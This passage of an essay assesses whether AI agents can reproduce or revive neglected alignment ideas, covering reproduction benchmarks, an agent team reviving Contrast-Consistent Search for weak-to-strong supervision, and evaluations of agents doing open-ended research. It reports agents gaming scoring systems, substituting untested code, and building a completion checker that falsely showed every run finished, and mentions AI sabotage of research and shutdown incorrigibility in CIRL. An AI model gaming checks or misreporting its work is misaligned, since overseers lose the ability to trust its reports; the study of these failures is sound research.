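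Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A reader replying to ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, posted a recount that shows one cause. The reader found 405 claims that the judge had marked "verified" in one logbook and "falsified" in another. In one case, an agent tested a mathematical claim at a boundary value included in the claim, and the claim failed. Another agent tested values inside the boundary, attributed a miss near the boundary to slow convergence, and received a "verified" verdict. The judge assessed each logbook on the evidence it contained, so its verdict described the quality of that attempt and could not settle whether the paper was right.

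An attempt to reproduce an alignment paper can involve very little. *The Obfuscation Atlas* studies where honesty emerges when developers train a model with automatically checked rewards, and it looks for deception using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, describes an attempt in which a small commercial model answered five mathematics problems. It got two right, and its correct answers were longer than its wrong ones. The logbook's estimate was two toy-scale findings and no verified ones, which was fair. Someone who knew only that an agent had tried the paper could easily think the idea had been tested.

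### Are old alignment experiments harder?

These benchmarks use recent papers, so their success rates may not apply to experiments from 2018 or even 2024. Old code often depends on libraries that have since changed. RECLAIM's agents had a similar problem with current papers because some packages had no ready-made version for its cluster's processors. On one paper, DeepSeek rebuilt the missing package from source code and then checked its work. On another, it substituted its own untested version, and the auditor disqualified the result. An agent repairing an old experiment can invalidate it with a similar substitution without anyone noticing.

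Agents seem good at spotting such obstacles. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested them against problems people had reported on GitHub, a site where researchers share code. According to OraCore, the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one related problem for about 90% of the papers, but that doesn't mean it could remove all the obstacles.

A retired model is harder to replace than a software library. If a company withdraws a model it offered only through a paid service, nobody outside the company can exactly repeat experiments that used it. RECLAIM excluded papers that needed such services. The guide for agents in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* allowed them to substitute a similar open model unless the original model was itself the research contribution. That is reasonable for many papers, but it would change Khan and colleagues' debate experiment, which depended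 on how well GPT-4-Turbo could argue and how much weaker the judges were.

Incomplete write-ups also make experiments harder to reproduce. Even among RECLAIM's peer-reviewed papers, only 20 of 100 stated their computing needs clearly enough for the team to use the figures directly. A forum post about an alignment idea may include no experimental settings and no result to reproduce. An agent alone also can't repeat an experiment that needs human judges, even if the write-up is thorough.

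If an agent repeats an abandoned experiment and also finds no benefit, the idea may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. RECLAIM largely avoids this problem because most of its targets are successes, and broken code is much more likely to show no difference than to produce a success by accident. An agent repeating a null result can check for mistakes by including a case that ought to work. In a debate experiment, for example, judges who can read the whole story should do much better than judges who see none of it. If they don't, the set-up is faulty and the null result isn't evidence against the idea.

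Old experiments are also easier to reproduce in some ways. Many early alignment experiments were tiny by current standards. The 2018 debate experiment, for example, used public images of handwritten digits, and the paper reports exact success rates that an agent can try to match. RECLAIM's agents scored best on the group of papers that needed the least compute, averaging 4.8 out of 10, compared with 2.5 on the group that needed the most. Old experiments that only prompt a language model also need little compute, since nobody has to train anything. Agents are also more likely to have seen a well-known old paper's code during training, which makes the rerun easier, but reproducing a result from memory is poor evidence that an agent could reproduce an obscure paper.

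### Reproducing a result and testing the idea

An agent can reproduce an old experiment perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the idea it tested. A faithful rerun of Michael and colleagues' debates between GPT-4 debaters should again show no benefit, but Khan and colleagues found one after changing both the model and how they used it. If people abandoned an idea because the models were too weak, rerunning the experiment with the same models repeats the false negative.

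A successful rerun can also be misleading. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* discusses Chris Drummond's argument that rerunning an author's code is desirable but not enough for good science. If a bug in the code produced the result, a rerun will reproduce the bug. Some results also change dramatically after slight changes to the experimental set-up. An independent re-implementation is better evidence than a rerun that the idea, as written, produces the published result.

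Testing an old idea on current models also removes the agent's best safeguard, the published numbers. Successful agents in RECLAIM checked the parts they rebuilt against those numbers, but a paper has no results for models that didn't exist when it was written. An agent can recover some of that protection by working in stages. It first reproduces the old number with the old model, or the nearest available substitute, to show that the code works. It then changes only the model and reruns the comparison, including the baseline, since a better model may do well without the method. It changes the prompts, the training or the task only after that.

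Each stage adds cost, and the last could continue indefinitely because there is always another variation to try. The $66 figure is the cost of reproducing a known result. Deciding which variations would test an old idea fairly is closer to open-ended research, where agents have a much weaker record.

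## Have AI agents made neglected alignment methods work?

The closest documented case of agents making a neglected alignment method work is an experiment in which Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave a team of agents an open research problem and let them choose their own methods. One of the agents' best methods used Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a 2022 technique that critics had judged inadequate for its original purpose.

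### Weak-to-strong supervision

The agents worked on a form of scalable oversight, the problem that debate also addresses. Here the aim is to train a model well even though its supervisor is less capable and makes mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this with a small model in place of the human supervisor.

The experiment needs three measurements. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and record its accuracy. They then have it label new examples, errors included, and train a larger model on those labels. Finally they train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the small model and the ceiling that the weakly supervised model closes:

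PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A large model that reaches 65% under weak supervision has a PGR of 0.25, and one that reaches 79% has a PGR of 0.95. A large model that does worse than the small one, at 55%, has a PGR of −0.25.

A student model can beat its teacher because it may already have learned most of what the task requires from its original training text. The teacher's labels only have to bring that knowledge out. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. An extra training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on reward modelling, where the model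 predicts which chat responses people will prefer.

### Nine agents and one score

Wen and colleagues chose a chat-preference task of this difficult kind. Their teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, both small by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. The best PGR they achieved was 0.23, on test data that included examples from sources not used in training.

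They then started nine agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and the code for the existing methods. The agents could share findings on a forum and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Nobody told them what steps to follow. After five days and 800 total agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

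The agents' $18,000 is probably more than the human effort cost. At $100 an hour, two people working eight hours a day for seven days cost about $11,000, not counting their computing. But the $18,000 bought far more hours of work. It comes to $2,000 for each of the nine agents, less than half the $5,000 that the cost model assumed for testing a dormant idea, although each agent could also draw on what the other eight had learned.

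Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, and each recovered more than twice as much of the gap as the human-tuned baseline.

| Method | PGR | What it does with the weak teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Favours labels that agree with a probe of the student's internal activity |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects the labels |
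| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half that best fit the student's own grouping of the examples |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens the labels on examples that the student has trouble learning |

They also report that agents succeeded in many directions the team had expected to fail. This may matter because researchers often drop ideas they expect to fail. But the team doesn't explain its doubts or list the directions, so we can't tell whether CCS was one of them, or whether anyone outside the team shared those doubts.

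### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

A language model trained to imitate people may repeat a common misconception even if its internal representations distinguish the misconception from the truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find that distinction without using the model's answers or any human labels.

In CCS, a researcher takes yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Exactly one version in each pair is true. The researcher runs the model on both and records its activations, the numbers that represent each version inside the network. The researcher then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the most obvious difference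 within a pair would be the last word.

The researcher then trains a probe, which picks out one direction in the space of activations and converts a statement's position along it into a probability of being true. If the probe gives the "Yes" version probability p⁺ and the "No" version p⁻, its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of the probabilities is near zero. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If a probe outputs 0.5 for everything, the first term is zero but the loss is 0.25.

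The CCS loss is zero whether the probe gives a statement and its negation probabilities of 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. CCS can therefore find a direction that separates true statements from false ones without identifying which group is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored the probe under both labellings and reported the better result.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, while a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Starting the prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% when the researchers asked it directly, but CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could recover what a model knew even when its answers were false. However, the misleading prompts had little effect on most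 of the other models, so this evidence came largely from one model.

### What the critics found

The case for CCS assumed that few features inside a model would be as consistent as truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss equally well. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version of a question 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and reverse them when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and the lower is always zero, so the loss is perfect even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

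The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, so the team at Google DeepMind looked for cases where it did. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes learned to detect which word was present, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her answer to each question, and almost half the CCS probes still learned her view on the affected examples.

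Alice's case is the most worrying for alignment. A method for checking an AI system's honesty is of little use if it can return what some person would say instead of the truth, and the person's answer may be more prominent inside the model.

The loss function may not have contributed much. Once the pairs of statements exist, it can be replaced with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that a PCA method was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the 2022 experiments, which would mean that most of CCS's effectiveness came from the pairs.

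Other tests found further limits. The 2022 experiments had used training sets balanced between the two answers, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that an unbalanced set can prevent CCS from working. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), whose lead author later led the agent study, used CCS as a baseline for a new method. On checking mathematics solutions, CCS scored 67% and the new method scored 77%. On Alpaca, a set of chat responses, CCS scored 53%, little better than guessing, and the new method scored 68%.

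### Was CCS ever abandoned?

Researchers never stopped working on CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to stop it from picking up distracting features. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (late 2025) built new measures on it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) used CCS to study how a model's representation of facts shifts during a chat, keeping the 70 of 100 probes that were accurate enough on a set of general questions.

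*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) re-examines the mathematics of CCS. With one model, CCS averaged 99% accuracy on statements about cities but only 54% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On some datasets, its accuracy also varied with the random numbers used to start training. Schouten and Bloem found that the second term in the loss pushes the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot, which helps to explain why prominent features distract it. Their reformulation can be solved exactly, so it gives the same probe every time, with accuracy similar to CCS.

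Two months before Anthropic announced the agents' results, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) reported a stress test of CCS and other methods for drawing accurate answers out of a model. None of the methods performed reliably when tested with distracting features, unbalanced training sets, and questions without a definite answer. The team included an Anthropic researcher, so people were still studying CCS at the company where the agents used it.

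CCS therefore doesn't fit the definition of a dormant idea, because people were working on it and Farquhar and colleagues had refuted the central argument for it. Researchers had become less hopeful that CCS alone could tell them whether a model was being truthful, and the agents used it in a smaller role.

### What the agents added

The agents' method uses CCS to help decide which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. It trains a CCS probe on each layer of the student model and keeps the one with the lowest loss. CCS doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true", so the method uses the end that agrees with the teacher more often. It then gives more weight to examples on which the probe and the teacher agree, and much less to the rest.

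A made-up example shows why this could work even with a mediocre probe. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, the probe is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will both be right on 45.5% of examples and both wrong on 10.5%. Among the 56% on which they agree, the label is correct about 81% of the time, so a student trained on those examples gets more accurate labels than the teacher alone would provide. If the probe has learned an irrelevant feature and is right only half the time, the labels on which they agree are still 70% correct, so the student loses some data but its labels are no less accurate. An irrelevant feature that also misleads the teacher would do more damage, because the teacher and probe would then agree on wrong labels more often.

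After a round of ordinary training on the reweighted examples, the method refines the student with an evolution strategy. This makes small random changes to some of the student's parameters and moves them in whichever direction improves a score. The score rewards predictions that are confident and that reverse when the two chat responses swap places, so it requires no correct answers. The method repeats everything from 16 random starting points and averages the resulting models' predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

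We can't say how much of the 0.93 is due to CCS, because the reweighting, the evolution strategy and the averaging could each have produced much of the gain. Wen and colleagues report that their agents usually ran extensive ablations, removing one component at a time to see whether performance suffered, and so had already discarded most parts that didn't help. That is some reason to think the CCS probe contributed, but they give no result for this method without it. A useful test would replace the probe with a PCA direction, and then with a random one, and leave the rest unchanged. If PCA did equally well, we could attribute the performance to the paired statements, as in the original experiments.

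The idea behind CCS arguably deserves more credit than the probe. The evolution strategy's score rewards consistency and confidence, as the 2022 loss did, but applies them to the model's answers instead of its activations. An ablation that removed only the probe would not measure this contribution.

People may have helped choose CCS too. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. CCS would then be an obvious choice, since its inventors had published a paper and code.

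### Rescuing an idea from a failed run

An agent can also save an idea by working out why an experiment went wrong. Wen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing what to try next. One was an evolutionary search that used only scores, keeping and modifying the ideas that scored well. The other was a language model that read the records of each run and decided for itself.

They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical case. During training, each step changes the model's parameters by an amount that depends on the gradient, a measure of how the loss changes with each parameter. Sometimes the gradients become very large, the steps overshoot, and the student ends up performing worse than its teacher, which gives a negative PGR. A search that uses only this score might drop the whole research direction. An agent that reads the logs can notice the growing gradients, adjust a setting such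 as the step size, and test the same idea again.

People normally debug experiments this way, but only when they care enough about the idea to spend an afternoon on it. Diagnosis that takes little human effort could therefore remove one common source of false negatives. The evidence is only suggestive, however. Wen and colleagues prefer the second approach because of patterns they saw in their development logs but did not validate at full scale, and their example doesn't include a specific idea that an agent rescued.

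Judging from the logs, giving agents a long list of old ideas may work poorly. When the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress than when they started from vague directions. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and committing to them early wasted computing that the agents would otherwise have moved elsewhere. Agents also did worse with a fixed sequence of steps, because it rushed them into full experiments before they had run a small test of the assumption behind an idea. A list written by people might be better than Claude's, but an agent working through it would probably still need permission to change or drop ideas.

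### Different starting points

The nine agents that reached 0.97 each started with a different assigned direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigned directions. That team did worse, though Anthropic says it scored almost triple the human baseline, which implies a score a little under 0.7.

To see why, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the agents were spread across them. Nine agents in nine different families would score log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and nine in the same family would score zero. The agents stayed spread out when they were assigned directions, but without them they soon converged on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

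With only one team in each condition, luck could account for some of the difference in scores. Starting from human ideas also brought no improvement in the later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which suggests that the benefit depends on the problem. But if agents left to themselves crowd into a few popular approaches, they may never try a neglected method unless somebody assigns it to one of them.

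### How far the results carry

One forum contributor, who is otherwise enthusiastic about automating alignment research, suspects that people would have outperformed the agents if they had run as many experiments. Nobody has tested this. The two authors spent a week adjusting existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones, so the comparison can't show that agents have better ideas. Paying researchers for 800 hours at $100 an hour would cost about $80,000, excluding computing costs. Whether the agents succeeded through insight or persistence may not matter much to someone deciding whether to test a neglected idea, because such ideas usually haven't received persistent work.

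Running many experiments also means that some methods will score well by chance. Suppose an agent tries 100 methods that all have a true PGR of 0.5, and random variation typically shifts each measured score by about 0.1. The best measured score will be about 0.75. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made their test set part of the development process. Agents sometimes raised their scores by exploiting the datasets or the scoring system instead of solving the problem, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Anthropic says that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

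Tests on new data offer better evidence. The team applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, changing their settings but not their design. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's direct answers to the questions, which were much weaker for code. This second method doesn't seem to be the CCS one, so the closest thing to a revival may never have been tested on a second dataset.

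A trial of EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, was less encouraging. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the method improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out the model's preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two responses. That may be right, but the method is now in the same position as many abandoned ideas, with one disappointing test and a plausible explanation for it.

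The small models could also have created false negatives. Directions that used reinforcement learning, or that taught the student through examples in its prompt, mostly failed. Wen and colleagues think these might work on more capable models.

### The search for other revivals

A limited search found no other published case, up to December 2026, in which agents made a neglected alignment method work. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reuses the weak-to-strong environment to study how one agent can sway another through the findings it posts. The study isn't about the alignment results, so its evaluator returns stored scores, which provide no independent check on the original methods.

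The agents' CCS method scored highly, but the study doesn't compare it with an earlier version that failed. The developer whose agent found a bug in his old machine-learning project could compare the same project before and after. That makes it a clearer example of a revival, but the project wasn't about alignment.

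## Which abandoned ideas can AI agents test, and which resist it?

How well an agent can test an abandoned alignment idea depends largely on how anyone could tell whether the test had worked. The agents that used CCS had a server that scored every attempt, and an agent that reruns a published experiment can aim for the numbers in the paper. Many abandoned alignment ideas come with neither a scoring system nor published numbers to aim for.

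### Four kinds of check

Results are easiest to check when a program can score them. An agent can then try hundreds of variations and immediately see which ones helped, as in the weak-to-strong experiment.

A formal proof is almost as easy to check. If an agent writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can verify that each step follows. Someone still has to read the theorem to see what was proved, but they don't have to trust the agent's reasoning.

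Some ideas need human participants. An agent can prepare the materials and analyse the data, but it can't make people read faster. At $20 an hour, the human participants in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment would cost over $20,000, however cheap the agent was. Replacing them with a language model saves that money but may change the result. In the 2026 debate study, only the human participants benefited, so an agent that tested just the AI judges would have reported a failure.

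Other results are arguments, for example that a proposed definition of honesty captures what we want from an AI system. Only people who know the subject can judge these arguments, and they often disagree.

Many agendas need several of these checks. In debate, a computer could verify the theorems and a program can score AI judges, but experiments on human judges need people. Experts also have to decide whether success on short stories is good evidence that debate would work for overseeing scientific research. An agent could therefore settle one part of an old idea without addressing the part that made people give up on it.

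### Carlsmith's case for starting with checkable work

Carlsmith argues that the field should first automate the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check. His goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and he thinks this is easier to reach if people can tell good work from bad.

He begins with tasks where researchers only have to improve a metric. In ordinary science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. Scientists have a good record of doing this, which he credits to experimental feedback and formal methods. Fields with less of either tend to struggle. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

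Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, so automating it should be about as hard as automating biology or physics. Companies will want to automate those fields anyway, and their methods for evaluating AI-produced research may also work for alignment.

Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments to improve the tools for checking harder work. These include scalable oversight, interpretability and studies of how models behave on tasks unlike those they trained on. People would use these tools to judge conceptual research. Under this plan, a dormant oversight method such as debate would be worth revisiting early, because if it worked, it would make other old ideas easier to evaluate.

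He is less confident about the conceptual work itself. Philosophers and political thinkers have made progress, but their disagreements last much longer than those in experimental science. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good, so it isn't clear whose standard an automated researcher should meet. The field is young and has few examples of excellent work to train AI systems on. The checks have to be even stronger if an AI system might be sabotaging its research, and here too he is more hopeful about work that experiments can test.

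These doubts may be exaggerated. Carlsmith finds current systems decent at philosophy, and conceptual research doesn't have to wait for slow experiments in the physical world. He is also cautiously optimistic that people can build this automated researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

An untestable idea can also become testable. Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if no experiment can help by the time people need a verdict, and he lists the original debate and iterated amplification proposals as examples. Researchers have since run many debate experiments. Agents may now be able to test some other ideas that people abandoned as untestable. But the original worry was often about systems far more capable than today's, and a good result on a current model may not resolve it.

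### Five ideas and what would test them

Impact measures are penalties that discourage an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed one version in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They gave the system a set of extra goals and penalised any action that changed its ability to achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty for action a in situation s is

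Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The penalty depends on how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve various goals, compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase is penalized because it rules out any goal that needs the vase. Gaining power is penalized too, because increases in ability count as well as losses. Researchers tested the method in tiny grid worlds, and a follow-up used SafeLife, a larger game that measures side effects automatically. An AI agent could now test the method on AI systems that operate computers and count the files they needlessly delete. That test wouldn't show whether the penalty could restrain a much more capable system that was looking for ways around it.

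In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL, 2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described a game in which a person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from the person's behaviour. In simulations on a grid, robots learned more from people who chose instructive actions than from people who just did the task well. A modern test would need real people, whose behaviour is less orderly than a simulated person's. It should also include cases where the robot starts with wrong assumptions, because Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gave examples in which an error in the robot's model of the reward removed its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

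Iterated amplification trains a model on questions too hard for its supervisor. The supervisor splits each question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The improved model helps with the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program as the supervisor. The results showed that the training could work when a good way of splitting the question was already known, but not whether people can split the questions that matter. Carlsmith doubts, for instance, that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new string theory research, even in small pieces.

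Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check. In their 2021 report, Eliciting Latent Knowledge, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined an AI system guarding a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the footage looks normal. We want the system to report the theft, but training on human answers could teach it to report what a person watching the footage would believe. CCS probes failed in a similar way when they returned Alice's opinion. The report proposes training methods and, instead of running experiments, looks for a conceivable case in which each would fail. An agent could build models with planted knowledge and score how well a method recovers it, but a high score wouldn't show that the method has no plausible way to fail, which is the report's standard.

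Logical induction concerns reasoning about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treated probabilities as market prices. Their criterion is that no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. They proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion, but the one they gave is far too slow to use.

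| Idea | Original test | What a revisit would need | What would count as success | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | Grid worlds, then SafeLife | Computer tasks with measurable side effects | Less damage, including kinds the designers didn't list, with as many tasks completed | Automatic score |
| CIRL | Simulated people teaching a robot | Real people with unstated preferences | The assistant serves those preferences better and accepts correction even when its assumptions are wrong | Human participants |
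| Iterated amplification | Five algorithmic tasks, with a program as supervisor | Hard questions with known answers, which people or models split into parts | Better answers than the same model gives directly with equal compute | Automatic score, then human participants |
| ELK | A search for counterexamples by argument | Models with planted knowledge and misleading training labels | The method recovers the knowledge, and experts can't find a plausible way for it to fail | Automatic score, then expert judgement |
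| Logical induction | A proof that a very slow algorithm meets the criterion | A Lean version of the proof and a search for faster algorithms | A verified theorem about a usable algorithm, and a good argument that it helps with alignment | Formal proof, then expert judgement |

Agents could start on the scored experiments now. But none of these ideas has an agreed modern experiment, so someone has to design one that tests the idea fairly and decide what to do if it fails. The best direct evidence on how well agents handle such open-ended work comes from two unpublished machine-learning papers.

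### Two papers and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question from a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS but not made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

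One question was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to sound when new data made a model's predictions substantially less accurate, and it had to work without the correct answers for that data.

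Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each agent had $3,000 in API credits for the model, separate credit for GPUs, a virtual machine and open access to the web. The team extended the original five-day deadline to six days when the agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated a "Weak Reject". The team also worked around a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite.

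The agents did all the research engineering themselves, including repairing broken GPU set-ups, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. The original authors said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own and found a few minor results interesting. But they rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1.

The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He said those particular signals don't work in his experience either, so the agent's individual results may well have been right. The agent's own AI reviewer had also objected that failure with six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish the general claim. An agent that tried four impact measures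 and reported that impact measures don't work would be making the same mistake.

The personality agent seems to have given up on an idea before testing it properly. It had planned to show that changing a trait would also affect behaviour it hadn't trained, but dropped this goal after an early test found no effect. David Africa, the reviewer, thought the agent failed to produce certain harmful behaviours, which are already hard to produce, largely because its training sets were small and hand-made. A larger experiment might also have found nothing, but this one was too weak to rule out an effect.

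Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in fourteen hours and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both also had money left, having spent roughly $1,000 and $1,200 of their $3,000 in API credits.

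The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats, making smaller claims, rerunning experiments and adding checks. Neither tried a different approach, even though each could have had a fresh copy of the model start from scratch.

Reviving a dormant idea may require redesigning the experiment. Debate experiments produced null results until researchers redesigned them. An agent that had responded to the first null result by adding robustness checks and narrowing the claim would have made the failure look better established.

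### How much two rejections can tell us

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harder to please. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that members of their core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced the design or the interpretation. They published the reviews and records of the runs, but withheld the detailed logs for the paper that wasn't yet public.

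The instructions may also have encouraged weak negative results, because each agent had to produce a paper and couldn't report that it had failed to answer the question. Someone who asks an agent to revisit an old idea could allow "inconclusive" as an answer and require a minimum sample size before the agent reports that the idea doesn't work.

Revisiting an old idea also doesn't require work good enough for a top conference. A funder may only want to know whether the idea is worth a week of a researcher's time, and sound minor findings could be enough to decide that. But overconfident negative results would be as harmful here as in a conference paper.

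To see whether OpenClaw was the problem, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen method at a larger scale. It too ended with underpowered experiments and no new contribution.

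Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the team was looking for unpublished papers and for "adversarial collaborators", researchers who would challenge the team's assumptions from inside the project. A limited search found no results from these follow-ups as of the end of November 2026.

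### What newer models do with a scientist's idea

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models. They asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 tasks covered fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each scientist also set conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. The agents received these conditions along with the original paper, code and data, which is more than would be available for many dormant alignment ideas.

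Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. An AI judge found that 114 failed a set of integrity checks, most often because the paper didn't match its code or reported numbers that contradicted the records. The problem in the shadow evaluations was different, as Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in the final papers.

The agents did better than the zero suggests. A single failed item disqualified a paper, and 128 of the 135 papers lacked some required file or record, such as a dated plan. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and met at least 90% of the scientific conditions on four. Opus 5.5 passed every integrity check on four papers, and Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, did so on none. Newer models seem better, although the judge was GPT-6 Astra, which graded its own papers too.

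Lee and colleagues still found weak backtracking in 34 of the 64 runs they examined. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's method beat the existing one on part of the data but did worse on the full dataset and on all three new materials. The agent tried hard to improve the method, acknowledged that it had missed its targets, and wrote the paper anyway. Across papers, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better where it spent more time.

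In 58 of the 64 runs, agents were also too easily satisfied with their own checks. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its code scheduled only one setting. It then built a completion checker from the code's list of runs instead of the original plan, so the checker reported 41 out of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing. If an agent did this while revisiting an old idea, its report could list the decisive experiment as finished when it had never been run.

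Agents that choose their own research questions may produce sound but unambitious work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers graded five papers by such agents, giving average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. AI reviews are weak evidence of quality, but the pattern is plausible. An abandoned agenda at least supplies a question that people once thought worth asking.

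### Proofs are cheap to check

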